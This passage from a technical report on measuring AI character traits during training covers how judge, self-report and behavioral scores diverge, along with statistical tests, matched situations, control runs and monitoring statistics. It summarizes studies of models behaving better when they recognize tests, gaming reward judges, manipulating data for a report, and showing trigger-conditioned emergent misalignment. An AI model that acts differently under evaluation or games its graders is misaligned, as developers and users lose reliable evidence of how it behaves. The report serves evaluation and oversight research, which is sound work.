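| Checkpoint by situation | 175 | 35% |
| Error | 25 | 5% |

Two checkpoints are far too few for a precise estimate, but they show how an average can hide a change. Suppose the developer takes the judge rating from the advice conversations and the behavioral score from the quiz, both as percentages. Between checkpoints A and B, the judge rating rises by 20 points and the behavioral score falls by 20. The divergence is 40 points, with a standard error of 10, even though both scores are accurate and the average level of sycophancy has not changed.

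The split also shows why a score that is reliable in one situation may be a poor guide to behavior in others. Suppose that in a longer series of checkpoints the checkpoint variance is 50, while the checkpoint-by-situation variance is again 175 and the error variance 25. If the developer repeats the measurement, (50 + 175)/250, or 90 percent, of the variance between checkpoints reappears in the same situation, but only 50/250, or 20 percent, reappears in a different one. The 20 percent is the *r* of .20 from the Spearman–Brown example, so averaging over ten situations would raise it to 71 percent. Collecting unlimited replies in one situation would raise it only to 22 percent, because that removes only the error variance.

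A developer needs several replies per situation to separate the checkpoint-by-situation effect from error. Even then, the developer can't tell what caused a large effect, because training on the quiz itself could also have produced checkpoint B's low quiz score. The matched-situation test in the next section deals with this problem.

### When the situation is a test

Real context dependence can be harmless. A model may reasonably be warmer with a grieving user than with one who is debugging code. Context dependence becomes a safety problem if the model behaves differently because it recognizes a test, since developers use tests to predict how the model will behave with users. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they often look for signs of it in the model's written reasoning.

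Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during one experimental training run. They also found evidence that the awareness itself affected behavior. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when they believed they were being tested than when they did not. An improved test score could therefore partly reflect better recognition of tests.

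Suppose a model is sycophantic in 10 percent of the tests it recognizes and in 40 percent of all other conversations, and neither rate changes during training. If it recognizes 2 percent of tests at first and 20.6 percent later, its expected sycophancy score falls from 39.4 to 33.8 percent. The model seems to have improved by 5.6 points, but users see no change. With 100 replies per checkpoint, the standard error of a change is about 7 points, so a developer could easily miss the shift or mistake it for noise.

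A channel based on prompts that the model doesn't recognize as tests would stay at 40 percent, and the gap between the two channels would grow by 5.6 points. Channels probably differ in how easily the model recognizes them as tests. A personality questionnaire is hard to mistake for an ordinary request, and a quiz with a scripted objection looks much like a published benchmark, whereas a judge can rate replies to realistic messages. As awareness rises, a channel that the model recognized from the start may not change at all, while one that it is only beginning to recognize could change a good deal.

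Remarks in written reasoning are an imperfect measure of awareness. A model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, which makes the percentage too low. The percentage could also rise because training made the model comment on tests more often, even if it didn't recognize more of them.

If a model recognizes every test, its self-report, judge and behavioral scores may agree with each other but be wrong about how it behaves in ordinary use. Comparing the scores would not reveal this error. To detect it, a developer would need replies from real conversations, or test prompts that the model can't distinguish from real conversations.

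## Tests that separate the three explanations

Noise, Goodharting and context dependence can each explain a gap between two scores equally well. To tell them apart, a developer has to change one condition at a time and see whether the gap remains. The tests below are ordered mainly by how much compute they need. The first three need only saved checkpoints, while the last two need new training runs.

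| Test | If the gap shrinks | If the gap remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat both measurements | Much of it was noise | The difference is stable, so continue |
| 2. Use unseen items, then a different judge | The old items or the old judge produced it | The change is real, or the old and new measures share a weakness |
| 3. Score every channel in the same situations | The trait differs between situations | One channel has shifted on its own |
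| 4. Train a control run without the suspected reward | The reward caused it | Something else in training caused it |
| 5. Train with less of the suspected reward | More evidence that the reward caused it | The reward is an unlikely cause, unless a small amount is enough |

### Repeating the measurement and replacing its parts

The repeat measurement has to cover both channels at both checkpoints, with newly sampled replies. Developers usually investigate the largest gaps, which luck may have inflated, so the second measurement alone is a fairer estimate of the gap than the average of the two.

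Next, the developer replaces the items and the judge separately. If the gap disappears with unseen items, training or checkpoint selection has probably fitted to the old ones. If it disappears only with a new judge, the old judge's ratings have shifted. The new judge should rate replies from both checkpoints so that the developer can check whether both judges' scores show the same change.

Comparing levels across measures requires equal offsets and equal loadings, which are part of what psychometricians call measurement invariance. Geiser, Burns and Servera (2014), in *Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods*, show that testing for invariance gives extra information about how methods differ. Comparing changes requires only equal loadings, because constant offsets cancel. To check the loadings, a developer could have both judges rate a fixed set of replies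 written to show little, some or much of the trait. If one judge's ratings span two points and the other's span one, the developer would need to double the second judge's changes before comparing them with the first's.

Agreement between judges doesn't settle the matter, because Liu and colleagues found gaming that raised the scores of several judges at once.

### Matching the situations

Two tasks that look alike can be different situations for a model. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) includes two tasks in which a model checks whether experimental data meet statistical thresholds and then writes a report. The same models misbehaved in 66.7 percent of runs when the report was for a journal submission, often by manipulating the data, and in 4.5 percent when it was for a grant renewal.

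The effect of training can also depend on a single sentence in the user's message. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models on warmer versions of real chatbot replies. On factual and medical questions, the warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models'. The difference was 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness and 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration or deference toward the model.

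Using similar prompts for two channels isn't enough. A judge rating and a behavioral count can come from the same conversations, with the judge rating the text and the count recording what the model did. Self-report needs a separate conversation, for the reasons Kocielnik and colleagues found, but its items can name the situation.

### Control runs and doses

A control run keeps the data, the number of steps and the other rewards the same and leaves out only the suspected reward. The comparison is then:

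effect of the reward on the gap = divergence in the main run − divergence in the control run

If the control simply removes the reward, the model will probably change less overall, and any strong training pressure might have opened the gap. Ibrahim and colleagues addressed this by fine-tuning three of their models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning on these conversations didn't by itself make models less accurate. The researchers concede that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

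The original model can also serve as a comparison, but only for training as a whole. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) followed models through several stages of character training. Lying on factual questions fell after the fine-tuning stages, then returned close to its original rate after reinforcement learning based on a written constitution. Comparing only the first and last models would suggest that training had hardly affected lying, so a control for one stage has to start from the checkpoint just before it. The result for one behavior also doesn't carry over to others. On a different test, the share of subtly misaligned answers was 1.0 percent in the original model and between 15.0 and 40.5 percent after the constitution stage, depending on how the developers had presented the rules.

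A dose-response test compares training runs that differ in the amount of the suspected cause, such as the weight of the judge's score in the total reward. If the model is gaming the judge, the judge's score should keep rising as its weight increases, while the held-out scores rise less, stay flat or fall.

The relation between dose and effect may be far from linear. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on ordinary chat mixed with code that had undisclosed security flaws. They then asked questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck, and told the model to format its answer as a Python string. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time when 20 percent of the training data was insecure code, and only 25.0 percent of the time when 90 percent was. A developer who compared only those two doses might conclude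 that the code had little effect, so the series needs a run with none of the suspected cause. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), which trained models on tasks where breaking a rule earned more reward, also found that violations could become frequent even when such tasks were a minority of the training data.

Single prompts can show the opposite of the overall trend. Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment on some questions peaked at a medium share of insecure code and declined at higher shares. When they trained six models instead of three at three of the doses, the confidence intervals for the peak and the low point still didn't overlap. Averaging over many prompts better shows whether a dose has an effect, but it can hide failures on particular questions.

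A control run and a dose-response test both show what caused a gap, but only the matched situations can show whether the reward inflated the judge's ratings or really changed the model in the situations the judge saw.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants a model to be more independent, meaning less sycophantic, and rewards it for high independence ratings from a judge in advice conversations. The behavioral score is the number of correct quiz answers the model keeps when a user objects. The self-report score comes from a questionnaire.

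The developer puts the channels on a common scale by dividing each channel's change since checkpoint 0 by the standard deviation of its scores across prompts or items at checkpoint 0. Every scaled score starts at zero, so the gap between channels equals their divergence.

| Checkpoint | Judge rating | Self-report | Behavioral score | Judge minus behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
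| 1 | .5 | .3 | .3 | .2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | .5 | .4 | .6 |
| 3 | 1.4 | .6 | .3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.7 | .6 | .1 | 1.6 |

Each change has a standard error of .15, so the difference between two channels has a standard error of .21. The gap of .2 at checkpoint 1 is about one standard error and could easily be noise. At checkpoint 4 it is 1.6, more than seven standard errors.

The behavioral score rises with the judge rating at first and then falls back, much like the gold score under overoptimization, but this pattern doesn't settle the cause. The fall from .4 to .1 is only about two standard errors, and the developer picked out the highest point after seeing the data. The same curves could also arise if the model became steadily more independent in advice conversations while its behavior in quizzes barely changed.

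The developer therefore runs the tests on the last gap. Here are two possible sets of results, again measured as changes between checkpoints 0 and 4:

| Follow-up measurement | Results pointing to Goodharting | Results pointing to context dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat: judge in advice, behavior in quiz | 1.6, .2 | 1.6, .2 |
| Same judge, unseen advice prompts | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Different judge, unseen advice prompts | .3 | 1.5 |
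| Behavioral count in advice conversations | .1 | 1.4 |
| Original judge on quiz conversations | 1.3 | .2 |
| Self-report on advice, on quizzes | .6, .5 | 1.0, .2 |
| Judge–behavior gap in the control run | .1 | 1.4 |
| Judge–behavior gap at half the reward weight | .9 | 1.5 |

Repeating the test gives a gap of 1.4 in both sets, which rules out noise as the main explanation. Switching to unseen prompts also barely changes the gap, so the model hasn't just fitted the old prompts.

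In the first set, the original judge's ratings rise in both situations, but a different judge's ratings and the behavioral count change little in either. This gap nearly disappears without the reward and grows as the reward's weight increases. The reward has taught the model to write in a way that the original judge rates as independent. The self-report score is also about .5 higher than the behavioral score, perhaps because the model learned to describe itself in some of the same language.

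In the second set, both judges' scores and the behavioral count rise in advice conversations, and none of the scores changes much in quizzes. The model really has become more independent when it gives advice. The control run shows nearly the same gap, so the cause is probably something the two runs had in common, such as examples of frank advice in the training data. The two runs' gaps, 1.4 and 1.6, are indistinguishable because the difference between them has a standard error of about .30, even without counting variation between random seeds.

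### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

The logic of comparing several traits and methods at once comes from *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959), which points out that every test score reflects both a trait and a method of measurement. Two questionnaires may correlate because they measure related traits, or because people answer all questionnaires in a similar way. A researcher can't separate these possibilities with a single trait or a single method.

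Their matrix contains the reliability of each measure and the correlations between all combinations of trait and method. They set four conditions for these correlations:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should have correlations clearly above zero. This is convergent validity.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods.
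3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should relate to each other in the same pattern, whichever method the researcher uses.

The last three conditions concern discriminant validity, meaning that measures of different traits can be told apart. Campbell and Fiske thought that most psychological measures would fail the third. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, for example, other pupils' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, while their ratings of courtesy correlated at only .13 with courtesy on a word-association test. The ratings mostly reflected who was doing the rating, or a general good impression of the child.

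In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) criticize the original method for using observed correlations, which measurement error distorts, and for having no formal significance tests. They instead estimate the correlations between the underlying variables and test each condition statistically.

Meeting Campbell and Fiske's conditions doesn't prove validity, because methods that share an error can also agree with each other. *EviDial* (2026), a study of depression prediction, treated nine symptoms as traits and five assessment protocols as methods, and scored whether each symptom was assessable. Scores for the same symptom correlated at .738 across protocols, while scores for different symptoms within one protocol correlated at .309. Subtracting each participant's average, which removes a general tendency to score high or low on everything, changed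 these correlations to .620 and −.069. This pattern meets the conditions, but *EviDial* treats it as descriptive and says that it doesn't independently confirm validity.

Campbell and Fiske offer three explanations for why two methods disagree. Both methods may measure the trait poorly, one of them may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing, and the tendencies involved depend on features of each test. Goodharting belongs with the second explanation, since training has turned one score into a measure of something else, and context dependence is the third.

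In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) apply the matrix to language models, treating changes to the prompt as the methods. If translating the prompts changes a model's answers but paraphrasing them does not, they attribute the change to the method. For character traits, that conclusion is premature, because a change under one method could be a real difference between situations. Marsh and colleagues argue that the matrix's second dimension, which may consist of raters, occasions or situations, can be as meaningful as the traits.

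### Applying the matrix to training

To find out whether channels change together, a developer needs to correlate their changes, but doing this across the checkpoints of one run is misleading. In the worked example, the judge rating changes by .5, .5, .4 and .3 between successive checkpoints, and the behavioral score changes by .3, .1, −.1 and −.2. These changes correlate at .90, although the two scores end up 1.6 apart. The correlation is high because both channels improve most early in training, and it ignores the difference in their average change, which is what divergence measures.

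It is better to treat whole training runs as the units. The developer trains the model several times with different seeds, data or reward weights, measures how much each trait score changes on each channel in each run, and correlates those changes across runs. *Multitrait-multimethod change modelling* (2010) describes a statistical model of this kind for people. It separates true change from measurement error and compares change in a reference method with change in the others. This approach needs many runs. Geiser, Courvoisier and colleagues fitted a related model to repeated reports of depression and anxiety in 375 children, made by the children and their teachers. Few developers can afford hundreds of training runs, though dozens may be possible with small models.

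With a single run, a developer can still borrow the layout of the matrix and fill it with changes instead of correlations. Campbell and Fiske recommend including traits that should be unrelated, and a trait with an easy objective count is especially useful. In this invented extension of the example, the developer adds brevity, measured by the number of words:

| Trait | Judge rating | Self-report | Behavioral score |
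|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1.7 | .6 | .1 |
| Brevity | 1.4 | .1 | 0 |

The judge now rates the replies as much briefer, but they are no shorter. It has probably started rating good qualities higher in general, so most of the rise in the independence rating looks like a shift in the judge. If the brevity rating had stayed at zero, the result would be less informative, because training could have inflated the independence rating alone.

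### The one-factor check

Three correlations are enough for a simple test of whether three scores could all reflect one thing. Suppose A, B and C are standardized scores that depend on a single common factor, with loadings *a*, *b* and *c*, and their errors are unrelated. Then:

r_AB = ab, r_BC = bc, r_AC = ac

Multiplying the first two gives:

r_AB × r_BC = ab²c = b² × r_AC

For a standardized score, b² is the share of B's variance that comes from the common factor, so it can't exceed 1. If none of the loadings is negative, it follows that:

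r_AC ≥ r_AB × r_BC

If A and C are both closely related to B through one factor, they must also be related to each other to some degree. Random error can't cause a true violation, because more error in A or C lowers both sides of the inequality by the same proportion, and more error in B lowers only the right side.

Contreras applied the check to responsiveness, with self-report as A, the judges as B and the human raters as C. The judges' ratings correlate .53 with self-report and .59 with the human raters. The product of these correlations is .31 (.32 with Contreras's unrounded figures), well above the .18 correlation between self-report and the human raters. If a single factor produced all three correlations, it would have to explain .31/.18, or about 170 percent, of the variance in the judges' ratings, which is impossible. The judges therefore seem to share one component with self-report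 and a different one with the human raters.

But all three correlations are estimates from 25 models. The shortfall was −.14, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −.36 to .07. Because the interval includes zero, a single factor remains possible. If the interval narrows with the square root of the sample size, it would take nearly 60 models to exclude zero with the same shortfall. That estimate holds only if the models are independent, but several of Contreras's came from the same developers and shared training data and methods, so his effective sample was smaller than 25.

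The result also weakened when Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks. The three correlations were then .67, .58 and .30, so the product of the first two was .39 and the shortfall was only .09. Part of the original shortfall may therefore come from style.

Passing the check is only weak evidence for a single factor, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations that satisfy the inequality in each direction, even when there are several factors. A clear failure is more informative. If the check is applied to changes across many training runs, a clear failure with the judge in the middle would mean that the judge rating moves with self-report for one reason and with behavior for another.

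### Mixed cases

A gap often has more than one cause. When the judge rated advice conversations and the behavioral score came from a quiz, a developer who has a behavioral count for both situations can divide the gap into two parts:

judge in advice − behavior in quiz = (judge in advice − behavior in advice) + (behavior in advice − behavior in quiz)

The first part is the difference between the judge score and the behavioral count in the same situation, and the second is the difference in the behavioral count between situations. Suppose the judge score changed by 1.7 in advice, while the behavioral count changed by .7 in advice and .1 in the quiz. Of the total gap of 1.6, a shift in the judge would account for 1.0 (1.7 − .7) and context dependence for .6 (.7 − .1). This assumes that the judge and the count have equal loadings, and that training hasn't shifted the count itself.

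The hardest mixture arises when training changes a trait only in situations that resemble the training prompts. Dubiński and colleagues produced such cases while studying emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly in unrelated areas. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. They then asked pairs of questions that differed only in their setting. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

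The insecure-code models behaved the same way. Without the instruction to answer as a Python string, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 percent in GPT-4o and 2.1 percent in GPT-4.1, even when 90 percent of the training data was insecure code. With the instruction, the rates were 25.0 and 43.3 percent. After extra training on as many as 10,000 ordinary helpful replies, a model could pass the standard questions and still fail when the prompt contained code-like cues.

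These results show that the second test can wrongly suggest that the model only fitted the old items if the unseen ones are all generic. The gap may disappear on generic items even when the model has learned something broader, as it had when the fish recipes led to misconduct unrelated to cooking. Unseen prompts should therefore come in pairs, one that resembles the training prompts in topic or format and one that doesn't. If the change appears only in the old prompts, the model has fitted them. If it also appears in the new prompts but only in the similar half, the change is real but local, and if it appears in both halves, it is general.

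Pairs work only if the developer thinks of the right cue, which can be hard to guess. Some of the models had a sentence in their training prompts that presented the bad behavior as acceptable. After training, a sentence of similar form could trigger misalignment even when it meant the opposite. The best source of candidate cues is the training data, including its system prompts and formats.

Whether a local change counts as Goodharting depends on what the developer claims the score measures. Suppose the reward covers only advice conversations, and the model really becomes more independent in them. The judge rating is then an accurate measure of independence in advice, but it has risen much more than the model's independence in general. The control run and the dose-response test would both indicate that the reward caused the rise, as they would if the model had fooled the judge. In this case,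 however, the behavioral count in advice conversations would also have risen.

A developer also cannot assume that training affects only the tasks it targets. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, models that had learned to break rules for reward also broke them in new tasks and scenarios.

### What three channels cannot identify

Even without noise, the three observed changes, one per channel, depend on at least four unknowns: the change in the trait and a possible shift in each channel. If all loadings are 1, each row below exactly reproduces the changes of 1.7, .6 and .1 at the end of the worked example.

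| Explanation | Trait | Judge shift | Self-report shift | Behavior shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The behavioral score is right | .1 | 1.6 | .5 | 0 |
| The self-report is right | .6 | 1.1 | 0 | −.5 |
| The judge is right | 1.7 | 0 | −1.1 | −1.6 |

To choose between the rows, the developer has to assume that one channel has not shifted. The developer has to justify that assumption by how the channel works, not by the scores, for example by showing that nobody trained or selected on it and that its errors have little in common with the judge's.

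A fourth channel would not remove the problem, because it would bring a possible shift of its own.

Measuring three channels in three matched situations gives nine changes. If each channel's shift is the same in every situation, then three trait changes, one per situation, and three shifts, one per channel, must account for all nine. A cell that doesn't fit this pattern, such as a judge rating that rises only in advice, shows the developer where to look. But adding .5 to all three trait changes and subtracting .5 from all three shifts leaves the nine changes the same. A model that behaves better whenever it recognizes a test could therefore produce the same table as a real improvement in the trait.

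## Following the gap from checkpoint to checkpoint

The tests in the previous section are for a gap that a developer has already noticed. To notice one in time, the developer needs scores that are comparable across checkpoints and a statistic that shows how the channels' scores change relative to each other.

### What to record at each checkpoint

The items, prompts, sampling settings and judge should stay the same throughout the run. The judge is the hardest to hold constant because its provider may update it without notice. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) also lists such updates as a cause of drift. Running a saved copy of an open judge model avoids these updates.

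It is worth saving more than the average scores:

- the score for every single item, which the developer needs to calculate standard errors
- the replies themselves, so that a new judge can rate the whole series if the old one becomes unavailable
- the exact wording of the items and of the judge's instructions, and the order in which the model saw questionnaire and task
- reply length, the share of refusals, and the share of replies without a usable answer

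The common scale from the previous section's worked example has to use the reference checkpoint's standard deviation for the whole run. If a rating rises by .2 points and the reference standard deviation is .5, the scaled change is .4. If training also makes the replies more uniform and the standard deviation falls to .25, recalculating it would double the apparent change to .8. This is a realistic risk, because Rajput and colleagues found that fine-tuning made questionnaire answers less variable.

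Another reason to take the reference checkpoint from after the main post-training stages is that post-training can itself shift self-report scores. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that self-descriptions involving warmth and absorption rose in 62 of 67 pairs. If the reference were a base model, every later gap would include that shift.

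Asking a model about AI assistants in general can help interpret a change in its self-report. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behavior in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer in each school or university subject. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behavior at .04, while their predictions about capable AI agents in general correlated with it at .16. The models also predicted less harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general. If a model's answers about itself and about AI assistants in general change together during training, its idea of AI assistants may have changed, and its self-report is then weak evidence of a change in its own behavior.

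### Three statistics for a changing gap

Let P be the optimized channel's score and H the held-out channel's score, with Δ again meaning "change since the reference checkpoint". The simplest statistic is the divergence from the first section:

change in the gap = ΔP − ΔH

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, use two others. The rolling correlation is the correlation between P and H over a window of recent measurements. The regret gap is the gain in P minus the gain one would expect from the change in H:

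regret gap = ΔP − α × ΔH

α = covariance of P and H / variance of H, both during an early warm-up period

α is the slope of the line that best predicts P from H. If the optimized score rose by 2 points for every point on the held-out score during the warm-up, α is 2, and a later rise of 1 point in H accounts for 2 points in P. When α is 1, the regret gap equals the change in the gap.

The table applies all three statistics to invented runs with five checkpoints. The correlation uses all five checkpoints, and α uses the first three.

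| Run | P | H | Change in gap | Correlation | Regret gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P rises three times as fast | 0, .3, .6, .9, 1.2 | 0, .1, .2, .3, .4 | .8 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both flat | 0, .1, 0, −.1, 0 | 0, 0, .1, 0, −.1 | .1 | 0 | −.05 |
| H stops rising halfway | 0, .3, .6, .9, 1.2 | 0, .3, .6, .6, .6 | .6 | .88 | .6 |

The correlation is misleading in every row. It is perfect in the first run, although the scores end up .8 apart, because a correlation ignores the size of the changes. It is zero in the flat run, but this isn't evidence that the channels are unrelated, because neither score has changed and the correlation reflects only noise. In the last run it is still .88 two checkpoints after the held-out score stopped improving. Using only the last three checkpoints wouldn't help there, because a correlation is undefined when one score doesn't vary.

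The regret gap is zero in the first run because α is 3. This is correct if the judge's loading on the trait is three times the behavioral score's, but wrong if training was already raising the judge's score by more than the trait justified during the warm-up.

Noise makes α less trustworthy still. Random error in H increases its variance but not its covariance with P, so:

expected α = true slope × reliability of H during the warm-up

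Early in training, the held-out score has hardly changed, and most of its variation may be noise. If its reliability is .25, a true slope of 1 is estimated as .25. If both scores then rise by 1 point, the regret gap is .75 even without gaming. A control run without the suspected reward would give a better estimate of α if the trait changes enough during it, because the developer can use the whole run instead of the first few checkpoints.

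For routine tracking, I would be inclined toward the plainest option.

The change in the gap needs no calibration, and plotting P and H beside it shows which of them moved. Using the change as an alarm requires a threshold or a cumulative rule such as CUSUM, which the next section covers.

### A legal model that stopped giving answers

Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no questions from 16 legal reasoning tasks. Their study follows an optimized score and a held-out score through a whole run, though it isn't a trait study. They calculated the training reward, or proxy, from the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the reply, so a wrong answer could score as high as a right one. They also logged a "true" reward that had no influence on training. It was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a reply with no recognizable answer.

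| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward (smoothed, during training) | −0.5 | 1.7 |
| Accuracy on 320 test questions | .500 | .072 |
| Share of replies with an answer | .900 | .109 |
| Accuracy among replies with an answer | .556 | .657 |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The rolling correlation ended at −.02 and the regret gap at 1.10. The correlation stayed close to zero throughout the run, as one would expect from a reward that ignores correctness. It therefore didn't mark a point at which something went wrong, although Sahoo and Shenk take it as a sign that gains in the proxy had become independent of correctness. Each window covered only 128 measurements. If these were independent, the correlation between two unrelated scores would have a standard error of about .09, so small dips below zero mean little.

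The true reward reflected little of the collapse in accuracy. Before training, the model got 50.0 percent of the test questions right and 40.0 percent wrong, for an average reward of .10. Afterward it got 7.2 percent right and 3.7 percent wrong, for an average of about .035. Accuracy fell by 43 points, but the true reward fell by less than .07 because giving no answer scores better than giving a wrong one.

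The regret gap rose to about 2 at times, but its final value is hard to interpret. The smoothed proxy gained about 2.2 points, twice the final regret gap. In the formula, the difference must come from α times a change in the true reward. Since the true reward stayed near zero, the final gap probably depends heavily on α and on small fluctuations.

Sahoo and Shenk fitted α to the first 10 percent of training, assuming that the two rewards rise together in that period, but their early checkpoints cast doubt on this. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy rose from −.350 to −.088 while accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from .500 to .333, a drop of about two standard errors. Fitting α to accuracy at their three early checkpoints would give about −1.7. The later fall of .43 in accuracy would then lower the regret gap by .7, when it should raise it. This isn't the α of their run,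 because they used the true reward for the calibration, but it shows that calibrating on a warm-up period in which the rewards already diverge can make damage look normal.

Many of the answers may be missing because the token limit cut replies off too early. The prompt told the model to put its answer at the end, and generation stopped after 256 tokens. The proxy kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, more than fits within that limit, and the average reply grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to 250 in the second half. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet separate this explanation from a learned preference for not committing to an answer, and they suggest testing the trained model with a larger limit.

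Under both interpretations, the reward caused the gap. But if the limit cut off the answers, the fall in accuracy doesn't show that the model became worse at legal reasoning. The model gave too few answers to tell whether it did, only about 35 on the large test set and five on the smaller one, of which one was correct. The study also covers only one model and one seed. The share of replies with an answer is the most useful number for a developer tracking traits because it measures the problem more directly than any of the three statistics.

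### Self-assessment after realignment

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff measured self-report and harmfulness as models got worse and then better in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026). They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, which made the models harmful on unrelated topics. They then fine-tuned these models on correct answers or secure code. Including the three originals, they had 15 models.

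To measure harmfulness, the researchers collected ten replies to each of 320 provocative prompts. GPT-4.1 rated the replies, so the score is a judge rating in this report's terms. Only the most harmful of the ten replies to each prompt counted. For self-assessment, the models placed themselves between opposites such as "aligned" and "misaligned" in four question formats. In a separate test of intentions, the models said what they would prefer to do in hypothetical situations. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the table shows averages across the three model sizes.

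| Models | Harmfulness | Intentions | Self-assessment | Harmfulness minus self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, misaligned | .71 | .92 | .62 | .09 |
| Trivia, realigned | .43 | .09 | .14 | .29 |
| Code, misaligned | .39 | .19 | .36 | .03 |
| Code, realigned | .24 | .05 | .23 | .01 |

Across the 15 models, self-assessment and harmfulness correlated at .79, and Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that self-assessment can be used alongside behavioral tests to monitor models. But for the trivia models, the gap between the two scores tripled after realignment. These results are compatible because the scores rose and fell together, though they fell by different amounts.

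Most of the gap comes from the smaller models. Harmfulness in the full-size trivia model fell from .80 before realignment to .18 after it. The overall average after realignment was .43, so the two smaller models must still have averaged about .56, compared with .67 before.

Sampling noise can't explain a gap of .29. The realigned trivia models' harmfulness scores had a standard deviation of .39, which over 320 prompts gives a standard error of about .02. Question format matters more, since the trivia models described themselves as much more harmful when they chose between two words than when they gave a number.

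Counting only the worst of ten replies could produce much of the gap even if the self-assessments were accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that realignment reduces the share of harmful replies from 20 to 5 percent. The chance of at least one harmful reply in ten then falls only from 89 to 40 percent. A model that accurately described its typical behavior would lower its self-assessment to a quarter of its earlier value, which is about how far the trivia models' self-assessment fell. The measurement model represents the weaker response of the worst-of-ten score as a smaller loading near the score's ceiling.

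Goodharting in the strict sense is unlikely, because nobody trained or selected the models on their self-assessments. The second round of training may still have shifted self-report separately from behavior. Ordinary assistants typically give correct answers, so training a model to do the same might restore an ordinary assistant's self-description before it restores all of the behavior. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may have shaped the self-assessments directly, without any introspection by the model.

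Another plausible explanation is that a realigned model behaves well in most conversations but badly when provoked. The harmfulness prompts invited bad behavior, for instance by asking why women are less capable leaders than men, whereas the self-assessment questions described no situation. To choose between these explanations, a developer could score the average reply as well as the worst, add neutral prompts, and ask the model how it would respond to the provocative ones.

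The speed of realignment can be an artifact. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in reply length in the training data largely explained why a few good examples at first seemed to remove misalignment almost at once.

Whether self-report follows behavior also depends on the training data. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful material and asked each resulting model which of two AI systems it resembled, one aligned and one misaligned.

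| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Harmful replies, worst of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical and extreme-sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The models trained on code, security and legal advice rated themselves somewhat worse on the self-assessment scale than the original model did, at .28 to .41 compared with .04. A developer tracking changes in that score would have seen a warning, but the forced choice between two descriptions gave none.

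Earlier training can also change a model's self-report with little change in its behavior. When Weckauff and colleagues trained a model to claim consciousness before training it on harmful advice, its self-assessed misalignment increased but its share of harmful replies barely changed.

### When the behavior changes

Some metrics that developers log during training seem to shift before a model's behavior does. One is the gradient norm, the size of the correction computed at each training step, which can peak while a model is changing rapidly. Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that behavior changed later than that peak indicated. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that in Arnold and Lörch's work, style and persona changed first and alignment last, with alignment making up only about 3 percent of the total behavioral shift. A developer who examined only the checkpoints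 around the peak could therefore miss the change in alignment, which matters most. This order could also create a temporary gap between judge and behavioral scores if the judge responds to the new style before the model's choices change.

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps, with a control run on secure code for each. Only two models became misaligned with both random seeds. Misalignment appeared in seven runs. At the last checkpoint where the models in those runs didn't differ significantly from the control, they had learned 93 percent of the coding task on average. Monitoring therefore has to continue after performance on the training task levels off.

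The timing varied even within one model. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so a checkpoint schedule that suits one run may be too sparse for another. Misalignment may already have begun by these checkpoints, since a small shift can be real without being statistically significant.

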